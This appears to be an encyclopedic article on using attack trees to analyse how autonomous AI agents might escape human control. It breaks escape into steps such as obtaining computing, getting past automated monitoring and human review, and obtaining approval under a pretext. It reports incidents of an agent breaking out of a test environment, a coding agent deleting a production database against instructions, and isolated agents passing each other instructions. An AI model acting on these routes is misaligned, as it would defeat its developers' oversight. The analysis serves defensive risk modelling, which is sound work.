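# Attack trees for analysing how autonomous AI agents might escape human control

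## What attack trees are, and what loss of control means

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. The goal is at the top, and the branches below show which steps must be combined and which are alternatives. Security engineers have used attack trees since the 1990s to study computer systems, power grids and military electronics, nearly always assuming a human attacker. Loss of control, a newer term from artificial intelligence (AI) research, means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers and governments disagree about how severe and lasting this must be to count as loss of control.

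### From missile safety to computer security

The attack tree descends from the fault tree, a diagram of the same shape for accidental failures. According to a short history by Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree around 1961. The US Air Force wanted to know how safe the launch controls of its Minuteman nuclear missiles were. Bell Laboratories dated its study September 1962, and Boeing then adopted the method for the whole missile system.

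Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, describes the procedure in detail. The engineers put the unwanted event, an inadvertent launch, at the top. Under it they drew three branches: a fault that wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures that produce the launch events directly, and a combination of the two. Seven contractors analysed their own equipment in the same way, and an integrating contractor combined the analyses. Equations using AND and OR then gave the probability of an inadvertent launch.

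Two of Boeing's ground rules required analysts to follow each branch down to the level "where the probability of failure can be readily substantiated" and to treat failures as random. Both rules were reasonable for missile parts with known failure rates. They suit attacks less well, because an attacker looks for the step that will work, and there are no recorded failure rates for bribery.

Fault trees were later used in nuclear power, aerospace and chemical engineering, according to IEEE's overview *Fault Tree Analysis*. They reached security in 1991, when Jonathan Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, adapted them to describe threats. Edward Amoroso did the same in a 1994 textbook. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes how Weiss also introduced a first simple method for calculating with such a tree from the bottom up. His formalism was exactly the one that later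 became famous, but according to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) it went largely unnoticed until the end of the decade.

The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied for a patent on attack trees in December 1996. Two years later, he and three co-authors published *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), which set out a procedure for matching a system's weaknesses to its likely enemies. It described each adversary by resources, access and tolerance for risk, and proposed countermeasures only against attacks that such an adversary had the resources for and would want to make. Attack trees reached a wide audience in December 1999, when Schneier (1999) explained them in *Attack Trees*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, using a safe as the example.

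### Opening a safe

Written as an outline, Schneier's tree looks roughly like this:

- **Open the safe** (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find the combination written down
    - Get the combination from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop on the owner (AND)
        - Listen to a conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
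  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later

The root, at the top, is the attacker's overall goal. A leaf is a step that the analyst does not break down further, such as cutting the safe open, though another analyst might go on to ask how the burglar obtains a cutting tool. An OR node needs only one of its branches, so the four ways to open the safe are alternatives. An AND node needs all of them. Eavesdropping is the only AND node here, because the burglar must listen to a conversation and the owner must say the combination during it.

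A minimal attack set is a set of leaves that achieves the root but would fail if the attacker left out any one of them. Schneier does not use the term, but the tree above has eight such sets, seven with a single leaf and one with the pair of leaves under the AND node. Bribing the owner and also cutting the safe open would work too, but that set is not minimal because either step alone is enough.

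Schneier marked each leaf of his attack tree for an imaginary safe as possible or impossible, then worked out which nodes above them were possible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. This left two attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, and a defender would start with those. He then replaced the marks with prices. For a burglar without special equipment, the cheapest attack was a $20,000 bribe. If the defender raises the salary of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribes. The tree shows this in advance, but only if the analyst thought to include threats.

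Schneier applied the same reasoning to PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about key length. His attack tree for reading a PGP message included many ways to do this without breaking the cipher, such as obtaining the passphrase from the user's computer. These were much easier than breaking the cipher, so longer keys protected against an attack that a sensible attacker would not choose.

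In that example, the tree helped to find the weak points. A tree can also organise threats that analysts found by other means, as Adam Shostack explains in his textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014). For analysing AI agents, this second use is safer, because people have had little time to learn which threats a tree should include.

Several related diagrams are easy to confuse with attack trees. Fault trees use the same AND and OR logic, but their leaves are chance failures, whereas the leaves of an attack tree are someone's choices. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* cites researchers who consider the two essentially the same and others who insist they differ. An event tree runs forward from one starting event through the possible responses to it. For example, after the safe's alarm sounds, the guard may come or stay away, and the police may arrive in time or too late. An attack graph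 is a network of states or facts, such as "inside the building" and "holding the key", linked by the steps that lead from one to another. Many routes can pass through the same state, which a strict tree can show only by repeating branches.

### Agents, misalignment and oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that acts with some independence. It makes and carries out plans, uses software tools, delegates tasks and keeps working towards a goal when obstacles come up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) groups these abilities as agentic capabilities.

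*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with a person or organisation if it pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. A misaligned agent need not be hostile. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

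An agent's ability to do something is distinct from its propensity, meaning how likely it is to attempt it. In his attack tree for a safe, Schneier assumed that somebody wants to open it, although he let analysts give a leaf a value for the likelihood that an attacker would try it. It is uncertain whether an AI agent would want to escape human control at all.

Oversight means people watching an agent and stepping in, with or without automated help. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents from AI developers to reconstruct a typical arrangement for agents that write code inside a company. Software logs and flags what the agents do, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. An employee normally reviews the agents' code before it is merged into the company's codebase. Agents usually need a person's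 approval to run commands outside an approved list, and at least some run in a restricted environment.

Uuk and colleagues argue that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that a developer might also keep control of a misaligned one through sufficient safeguards. An attack tree is a way to examine those safeguards. The analyst assumes that the agent is misaligned and asks what would stop it from reaching the goal at the root of the tree.

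### Competing definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Carlucci and colleagues cite their report for a stricter definition than it gives, a permanent and irrecoverable loss of oversight. The report's 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase still used in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the old phrase left it unclear whether a case counted if recovery was possible but difficult and expensive. Under the new wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery,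 which is sensible because a recovery that is only expensive is still worth planning for.

The European Union sets a lower threshold for loss of control. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, defines loss of control as covering the dangers that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This definition sets no minimum duration, and the chapter mentions difficulty of reversal elsewhere only as one of several features that contribute to a systemic risk. Carlucci and colleagues interpret the Act as defining loss of control to include temporary deviations from intended behaviour, but the relevant passage, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human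 intent" and does not mention duration.

The two approaches differ on an incident in which an AI coding system wiped a production database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Stix and colleagues reason that such an event could count as loss of control under the EU code, since nobody could reliably direct the system, but would not count under the Safety Report, since regaining control was simple. They wrote before the report's 2026 edition, but the incident would not count under its new wording either.

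Their own proposal is a spectrum with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment.

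Stix and colleagues based the spectrum on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact, and 4 of those ended in extinction. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their plot cannot show a severe event that is brief or a minor one that lasts. The two axes are useful for thinking about loss of control, but there is little data yet to show that they vary independently.

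In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology grades loss of control on five levels and expects it to happen gradually. At the fifth level, corrective measures no longer work. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous system. They urge governments to agree on a shared definition.

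Carlucci and colleagues, writing about a year later, still found no agreed definition and proposed a narrower one for agents that a company uses internally. Under their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. The loss need not be permanent. A company that can switch an agent off at any moment may still have lost control if it learns of the agent's actions too late to prevent such harm. Ordinary software defects and security failures count only where they plausibly contribute to such a loss of control.

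The choice of definition determines the root of the tree. The EU wording reads most naturally as an OR node, which is satisfied if people cannot reliably direct the model, cannot modify it, or cannot shut it down. The Safety Report's wording requires an AND node, because the agent must get outside human control and recovery must also be extremely costly or impossible. A tree based on the Safety Report therefore needs branches about defeating the human response, which a tree based on the EU wording can leave out.

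*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that most of this literature never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a programming team might lose control of its code while the company keeps control of its computers. "The agent escapes control" is therefore too vague to be the root of an attack tree, but "the agent runs on computers that its developer cannot shut down" is specific enough.

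Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control weakens. Attack trees cannot represent the passive kind, because the top of the tree is an attacker's goal and passive loss of control has no attacker.

Even with an active agent, it is unclear how well a method that engineers made for human attackers on known systems can describe an agent that its own developer runs. Schneier told analysts to combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk. A developer knows some of this about its own agent unusually well, because it grants the access and can test the skill. But the agent starts on the inside, in some cases with permission to change the developer's code and potentially the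 systems that train and evaluate it. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees and event trees for this setting. They argue that such diagrams trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable triggering event, while control may erode without either. The problem became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running intruded into other computer systems.

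## Building a tree for an AI agent that escapes control

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that autonomous AI had attacked its computer systems. OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that the attackers were its own models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #78* (2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. According to Scientific American, OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit known software flaws, and an agent found an unexpected way out of the test environment. An analyst drawing an attack tree for such events must first decide which event belongs at the top.

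### Choosing the root

Phrases such as "rogue AI" cover several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to a system through technical methods or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that agents had already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

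Each type leads to a different tree. One way to turn them into roots is this:

| Type | Possible root | What the tree has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | An agent gains access to another organisation's system | That organisation's defences |
| Breaking out | An agent acts outside the environment where its developer put it | The limits of that environment |
| Full escape | Agents keep running on computers that the developer does not control | Outside computing, and how people might find the agents |
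| Insider infiltration | Agents inside an organisation work towards ends it does not know about | Permissions, monitoring and review |

The root of this section's example tree, G, is "agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge". This covers full escape, as well as infiltration where the developer does not know that the agents are running at all. Breaking in or breaking out could appear lower in the tree as a step towards G.

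G resembles what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls a rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. G adds a minimum duration of 30 days and leaves out agents that the developer knows about but has not permitted. The 30-day figure is arbitrary, but without some minimum, an agent that overran its task by a minute would count.

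"Knowledge" needs a definition too. An engineer might see an odd log entry and dismiss it. The analyst could decide that the developer knows only once someone has recognised the activity as unauthorised. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) explains how to specify a question about a tree so that it has only one answer, which is impossible if the root is vague.

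Analysts can also derive a root by negating a security requirement, then ask who would want the result and why. This method is called anti-models, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* traces it to van Lamsweerde and colleagues in 2003. Here the requirement is that the developer knows about every agent it is running, and its negation is close to G. An agent that writes code inside the company might want this result, but it is harder to say why.

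G is an intermediate outcome, like those in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its own models, and its definition doesn't mention harm. METR's (2025) review of that report lists nine pathways that could set up the conditions for a later catastrophe. Two, "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment", would satisfy G if they lasted 30 days unnoticed. Others, such as poisoning the training data of future models, could happen while the agent does its ordinary work in full view. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* likewise classifies possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. A tree for G can cover only catastrophes that involve one, so a developer would need other trees for the rest.

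### Dividing the root into steps

The whole tree has six leaves:

- **G: agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge** (AND)
  - **M:** the agent pursues this
  - **R:** it has computing to run on (OR)
    - **R1:** it uses the developer's machines
    - **R2:** it uses outside computing (AND)
      - **r2a:** it has the means to pay or gain access
      - **r2b:** it sets itself up there
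  - **O:** nobody finds and stops it (AND)
    - **O1:** automated monitoring misses it
    - **O2:** human review misses it

G is an AND node because the agent would not try without a motive, could not run without computing, and would no longer be running without the developer's knowledge if people found it. R is an OR node because either source of computing is enough. R2 needs both of its leaves, and in practice the agent must have access before it can set itself up. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes a gate for ordered steps like these, the priority AND. The plain AND used here still shows whether the attack is possible, but it leaves out the order, so it does not show that the developer may have time to intervene between the two steps.

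O is the easiest node to get wrong, because safeguards reverse the logic. If monitoring and review can each reveal the agent independently, the agent must get past both, so two alternatives for the defender become an AND for the attacker. But if people look only at what the software flags, and a flag has no effect until a person reads it, the agent escapes detection if either the software or the reviewer misses it, so O becomes an OR node. The analyst has to find out how the developer arranges its checks before choosing the gate.

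The wording of the root also affects O. Under G, finding the agent is enough to defeat it. A root about agents that the developer cannot stop would need another branch for whether the developer can shut them down.

An analyst could keep dividing nodes for a long time. R1 might become "the agent can start new work on the machines" AND "nobody accounts for the computing it uses". The usual advice, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, is to continue as long as new nodes add useful information and to stop at basic actions that people can easily understand and quantify. Different experts can then work on separate branches at the same time.

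Another useful test inside a company is whether one team could take responsibility for blocking the leaf. By that test, r2a is still too broad, because one department may control spending while another controls passwords. Most of r2b is outside the developer's control and depends on the businesses that rent out computing. An analyst who wants more detail can take candidate steps from a catalogue such as a loss-of-control threat matrix. But a general leaf such as "sets itself up on outside computing" lasts longer than one that names a specific technique, which goes out of date as soon as the software changes.

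The number of leaves on a route is a poor guide to its difficulty. The outside route has two leaves and the inside route has one because the analyst stopped dividing sooner at R1. Dividing R1 as above would give both routes the same number of leaves without making either harder for an agent.

### The two minimal attack sets

To find the minimal attack sets, the analyst replaces each sub-goal with its branches, beginning at the root:

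1. G = M AND R AND O
2. G = M AND (R1 OR R2) AND (O1 AND O2)
3. G = M AND (R1 OR (r2a AND r2b)) AND O1 AND O2
4. G = (M AND R1 AND O1 AND O2) OR (M AND r2a AND r2b AND O1 AND O2)

The last line contains the two sets. In the inside set, {M, R1, O1, O2}, the agent stays on the developer's machines. In the outside set, {M, r2a, r2b, O1, O2}, it runs elsewhere. An agent that used both kinds of computing would also achieve G, but that combination is not minimal. Fault-tree engineers call the equivalent sets minimal cut sets, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as the critical pathways to failure.

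A developer could block the route in the inside set by controlling its own machines so tightly that R1 is impossible. This would not stop an agent that can pay for computing elsewhere, because the outside set does not contain R1. Strict identity checks by companies that rent out computing might block r2a, but they would not stop an agent that never leaves the developer's machines.

Three leaves, M, O1 and O2, are in both sets, so blocking any one of them prevents G. A defender who works only on computing must block R1 and either r2a or r2b. On this evidence, monitoring, review and the agent's motives are the best places for a safeguard.

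That conclusion needs care for two reasons. First, "blocking" a leaf means making it impossible. A monitor that catches nine rogue agents out of ten does not remove O1 from the tree, and the analyst needs numbers to compare it with a partial safeguard elsewhere.

The other reason is that O1 and O2 each stand for different things on the two routes. A developer can log everything an agent does on the developer's own machines but may have no logs from a rented computer elsewhere, so its monitoring has to catch the agent on the way out. A more careful analyst would put separate monitoring and review leaves under R1 and R2. The two sets would then have only M in common, and better monitoring of the developer's machines would no longer count as protection against the outside route.

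The choice of gate at O matters just as much. If the checks work in series and O is an OR node, there are four minimal attack sets instead of two, because each source of computing can be combined with a miss by either the software or the reviewer. Neither check is then sufficient on its own, so a developer that improved only its software would still be exposed to inattentive reviewers. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, the leaves under O are good places for a safeguard but hard to block.

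### Motive as a step or an assumption

In most attack trees the attacker's motive is assumed, so M would not appear. Without M, the sets shrink to {R1, O1, O2} and {r2a, r2b, O1, O2}, and the tree shows only whether the safeguards would stop an agent that tried to escape control.

Including M makes the agent's motives one more thing that can fail. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes this approach, dividing the risk into misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the evasion of monitoring, which roughly match M, R and O. Researchers can measure each factor separately to find which one drives the risk in a particular model. Capability is broader than R, though, because an agent also needs skill to get past the checks under O.

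The framework lists five forms of misaligned motive: curiosity beyond what people have authorised, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth). An analyst could place these under M as an OR node. Some fit G better than others. It is easy to see how self-preservation might lead an agent to keep running in secret, but much harder to see how sycophancy would.

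Both versions of the tree are legitimate, but the version without M should come first. An analyst who includes M and considers it unlikely may conclude that G is unlikely and pay little attention to weak monitoring. That conclusion would depend on the leaf that people understand least. A developer also cannot assume that M is false. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and concluded that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

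### Adding the defender's moves

Apart from the failures under O, the tree so far leaves out what the defender does. In 2006, Bistarelli and colleagues proposed defence trees, which attach countermeasures to the leaves of an attack tree. In 2010, Kordy and colleagues proposed attack–defence trees, in which any attack node can have one defence node as a child, and vice versa. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* explains that analysts can divide a countermeasure into parts with AND and OR, as they would an attack, and that the attacker can counter it in turn. An ordinary attack tree is an attack–defence tree with no defence nodes.

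For example, a developer might attach a defence, D, to R1 by requiring that the machines run only work an employee has approved. The agent's counter-move, C, is to obtain approval under a pretext. With D in place, the inside set grows to {M, R1, C, O1, O2}, while the outside set stays the same. The approval rule adds a step to one route but does not block it, and its value depends on how carefully employees read what they approve. The developer would next consider a defence against C.

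*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) defines this formally. Every gate belongs to the attacker or the defender, and both sides choose which of their basic steps to activate. A string of ones and zeros records each side's choices, and the pair of strings is called an event. If the order of the agent's steps is M, R1, r2a, r2b, O1, O2, C, the inside route without a pretext is 1100110. This achieves G if the defender's string is 0, meaning there is no approval rule. If the defender's string is 1, the agent needs 1100111, which adds step C.

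This notation fits some leaves better than others. An agent can choose to seek approval, but it cannot make monitoring miss it simply by choosing to. O1 may occur because the agent disguises its work or because the monitoring software happened to be switched off that week. The second case is an accident, which belongs in a fault tree, so the tree for G mixes an attack tree with a fault tree. An analyst could separate them by treating monitoring as a defence that can fail in two ways, through deception by the agent or through an ordinary breakdown.

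Attack countermeasure trees, a similar method by Roy, Kim and Trivedi, also from 2010, distinguish detection from mitigation, the action that limits the damage. Attack–defence trees use the same kind of node for both. The distinction is useful for O because a developer may be good at noticing strange behaviour but slow to act on it.

### How an AI agent differs from a burglar

An AI agent is part of the system that the analyst is studying, unlike a burglar breaking into a safe. The defender can therefore retrain the attacker and so work on M directly, but the evidence is also less reliable. Uuk and colleagues note that a model can be deceptive about its alignment or its capabilities. If an agent fails a developer's test of whether it could set itself up on outside computing, r2b may be impossible for it, or it may not have tried.

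The agent also begins as an insider, so R1 is mainly about continuing to operate after its permission has run out, rather than getting in. Roy used attack countermeasure trees for a case study of malicious insiders, but those insiders were people, who cannot copy themselves.

Many copies of an agent may run at once, and different copies can meet different conditions of an AND node. One might gain access to outside computing and another might use it, provided the first can pass on what it obtained. Containing each copy separately may not prevent this. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that were isolated from each other but discovered a shared store of software where they could leave instructions. These instructions changed the behaviour of the agents that received them. An analyst who assessed each copy alone would have missed that route.

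Whether more copies help the agents depends on the root. Under G, each additional copy gives the developer another chance to notice something. If the root is instead that the developer cannot stop the agents, more copies help because only one has to survive. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that autonomous replication, in which an agent creates and maintains copies of itself, can let the agent spread beyond the developer's infrastructure and become harder to control.

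An agent may also have no lasting goal. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told *Scientific American* that the agent in the July incident had not gone rogue. It had a task, he said, and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". Such an agent does not want to run in secret for 30 days, so M as worded above would be false. But it might still run that long in secret, for instance if it obtained outside computing to finish a task and nothing there made it stop. M would then be unnecessary for G, and the tree would be wrong. Making M an OR node with two branches fixes this. In one branch the agent pursues G, and in the other G is a side effect of how the agent does its task.

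Gradual loss of control is harder to fit into an attack tree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how to detect loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a spectrum and develops a threat model for each end. At the catastrophic end, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources. At the other end, an institution is compromised. The paper also mentions mixed cases, such as an authorised system that begins to acquire outside resources without permission, or agents that work across several platforms while nobody oversees the whole.

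In such cases there may be no particular day on which control is lost. An analyst can set a threshold, such as the 30 days in G, but then an agent that ran unnoticed for 29 days is not counted. Several trees with successively more serious roots would lose less information, but they would still describe a slow process as a series of separate events, and the analyst would still have to choose each threshold.

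### Barrett and Baum's model of superintelligence

Researchers drew trees for AI escaping human control well before agents like today's existed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combined a fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows how decisions affect events. It studied superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In its scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it could dominate the world.

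The root was a global catastrophe that such a system causes. For the purposes of the model, Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity's losing control of its own destiny was not a catastrophe in itself, a position they called contestable. Six conditions had to hold together:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
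- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Half of these concern what the AI wants or chooses to do, so motive is a step in this tree rather than an assumption. The tree for G covers much less. It roughly matches one node far down in Barrett and Baum's model, "ASI escapes superintelligence containment", which they did not break down further. They only gave examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such as an AI that persuades its gatekeepers or pretends to malfunction.

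Barrett and Baum also made an error with the containment gate, or at least described it inconsistently. Containment has two layers, limits on the AI's self-improvement and restrictions on the resulting superintelligence. They wrote that containment fails if one layer "or" the other fails, but their next sentence requires both to fail. By their own definition, containment works if anything prevents the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, so the gate should be AND. An OR gate would count containment as lost while one layer was still holding, which is the same problem as at node O.

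Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody could say whether safe goals required every available safety measure or just one. If one measure is enough, the goals are unsafe only when all the measures fail, so the gate is an AND. If every measure is necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum suggested calculating the result for each combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each combination. An analyst who does not know how a developer arranges its monitoring and review could treat O in the same way.

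Most parts of the model also have a branch called "other", for unidentified kinds of AI and of failure. Including this branch is more honest than implying that the tree is complete, and the tree for G lacks one, but it is difficult to design a safeguard against "other". The model shows safeguards as decisions with arrows to the events they might influence. For example, boards that review risky research could affect each type of seed AI project differently. The part about human attempts to make goals safe has 30 bottom nodes, one for each combination of three approaches, five types of failure and two periods, and research on AI safety could influence all of them.

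Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of the model because they considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research, though they called adding numbers an important task for future work. Without them, the model can show that a review board might reduce the risk from a particular kind of project, but not by how much or whether the money spent on one would do more good elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar weakness in the wider literature on catastrophic risks from AI, which is hard to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting risk thresholds.

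## Calculating with the tree

To compare how much safeguards reduce the risk, an analyst gives every leaf a value, such as a probability or a cost, and then calculates each node's value from its children's, working up the tree. This is easy when each node has only one parent. If a leaf appears under two nodes, this method can give a wrong answer, and finding the right one may take far more computing.

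### Passing values up the tree

The analyst needs one rule for AND nodes and another for OR nodes. The rules depend on what the values measure:

| Measure | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | p₁ × p₂ × … | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… |
| Probability of the best single route | p₁ × p₂ × … | The largest value |
| Least cost | The sum | The smallest value |
| Least skill | The largest value | The smallest value |

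At an OR node, the attacker fails only if every branch fails, so the analyst calculates the chance of success by multiplying the branches' chances of failure and subtracting the result from 1.

The table below applies the first rule to the tree for G, "agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge". The six leaf values are invented to show the arithmetic. All refer to one model in use for one year, because values for different periods or numbers of agents could not be combined.

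| Node | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| M: the agent pursues this | Invented | 0.10 |
| R1: it uses the developer's machines | Invented | 0.30 |
| r2a: it has the means to pay or gain access | Invented | 0.40 |
| r2b: it sets itself up there | Invented | 0.25 |
| O1: automated monitoring misses it | Invented | 0.20 |
| O2: human review misses it | Invented | 0.50 |
| R2: it uses outside computing | 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.10 |
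| R: it has computing to run on | 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) | 0.37 |
| O: nobody finds and stops it | 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **G** | 0.10 × 0.37 × 0.10 | **0.0037** |

The result is about 1 in 270. Without M, which assumes that the agent does try, it is 0.037, or 1 in 27.

If the two checks work in series, O is an OR node with probability 1 − (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.60, and G rises sixfold to 0.0222. By comparison, doubling the probability of any single leaf would at most double G.

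Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the leaves are independent. Jahanian's *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the general rule for an AND node, which is to multiply the probability of one event by the probability of the other given that the first has happened. The value for r2b should then be the chance that the agent sets itself up on outside computing once it has access, and the value for O2 should be the chance that reviewers miss an agent that the software has missed. The latter may well be higher than the chance that they miss an average agent. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that neglecting common causes can lead to a serious underestimate.

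### Any route or the best route

An agent that takes only its best route has a lower chance of success. The developer's machines are the better source of computing, so R is 0.30 instead of 0.37, and G is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0030. This is 0.0007 lower than before. The difference is the chance that the agent cannot use the developer's machines but can use outside computing, and that the other two conditions are met, which is 0.10 × (0.70 × 0.10) × 0.10.

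The higher number, 0.0037, is the chance that at least one route works. It applies to an agent that can fall back on the second route, or to many copies that try both. The lower number applies to an agent that must commit to one route and chooses the one most likely to work. A developer needs the higher number to estimate its overall risk, and the lower one helps it decide which route to block first. Once that route is blocked, the agent's next best route matters. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a method for listing the best several routes in order.

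The total probability is defined as the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of leaves that achieve the root. The tree for G has six leaves and so 64 combinations, of which five succeed. All five contain M, O1 and O2. Four of them also contain R1, while the fifth omits R1 and relies on outside computing. The probabilities of these five again add up to 0.0037.

Fault-tree engineers often start from the minimal attack sets instead. The inside set has a probability of 0.0030 and the outside set 0.0010. Their sum, 0.0040, is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases where both routes work. Subtracting the probability of those cases, 0.0003, gives the exact answer. A large tree has too many overlaps to subtract, so Jahanian prefers a cautious approximation. The simplest is the plain sum, which is never too low and is close to the truth as long as every route is unlikely.

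The total also assumes that the agent loses nothing by trying again, but a failed attempt on the developer's machines might alert somebody. Jürgenson and Willemson worked out rules for calculating an attacker's exact expected outcome from a tree with several values on each leaf, but the computing time grows exponentially.

### What a tree means

Two analysts may draw different trees for the same system, but their answers should still agree. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) gives the standard account of when they do. It defines the meaning of a tree as a collection of attacks, each of which is a collection of leaves. How the analyst grouped the leaves has no meaning of its own. In the paper's example, a tree for getting a free lunch reduces to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window.

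Two trees are equivalent if they describe the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that two rules are enough to turn any tree into any equivalent one. The first merges an AND node with another AND node directly above it. The second splits an AND node that contains alternatives into one AND node for each alternative, which is how G broke down into an inside set and an outside set.

Calculating from the bottom up is valid if these changes never alter the result. This requires the rule for AND to distribute over the rule for OR, as multiplication does over addition. That is, *x* AND (*y* OR *z*) must have the same value as (*x* AND *y*) OR (*x* AND *z*). Least cost meets this condition. For example, 5 + min(3, 4) and min(5 + 3, 5 + 4) are both 8. The best single route and least skill also meet it. Most research on measures for attack trees still follows this approach, according to *An ontological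 lens on attack trees* (2025).

The cost of defending against every attack fails the test. The defender stops each attack by blocking its cheapest leaf, and the total is the sum of these costs. If blocking O costs 4, R1 costs 5 and R2 costs 6, and M is left aside, working up the tree gives min(4, 5 + 6) = 4. Working from the two separate attacks gives min(4, 5) + min(4, 6) = 8, because the cost of blocking O is counted twice. The sensible answer is 4, but the method does not always give it for equivalent trees.

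Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that total probability does not meet Mauw and Oostdijk's conditions, although Mauw and Oostdijk thought that all reasonable measures used in practice would. If an analyst redraws G as a choice between the inside set and the outside set and applies the usual OR rule, the result is 1 − (0.9970 × 0.9990) = 0.003997 instead of 0.0037. The OR rule treats the two sets as independent even though they share M, O1 and O2. An analyst can still safely calculate total probability from the bottom up, but only on a tree where each leaf appears once.

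### Leaves with more than one parent

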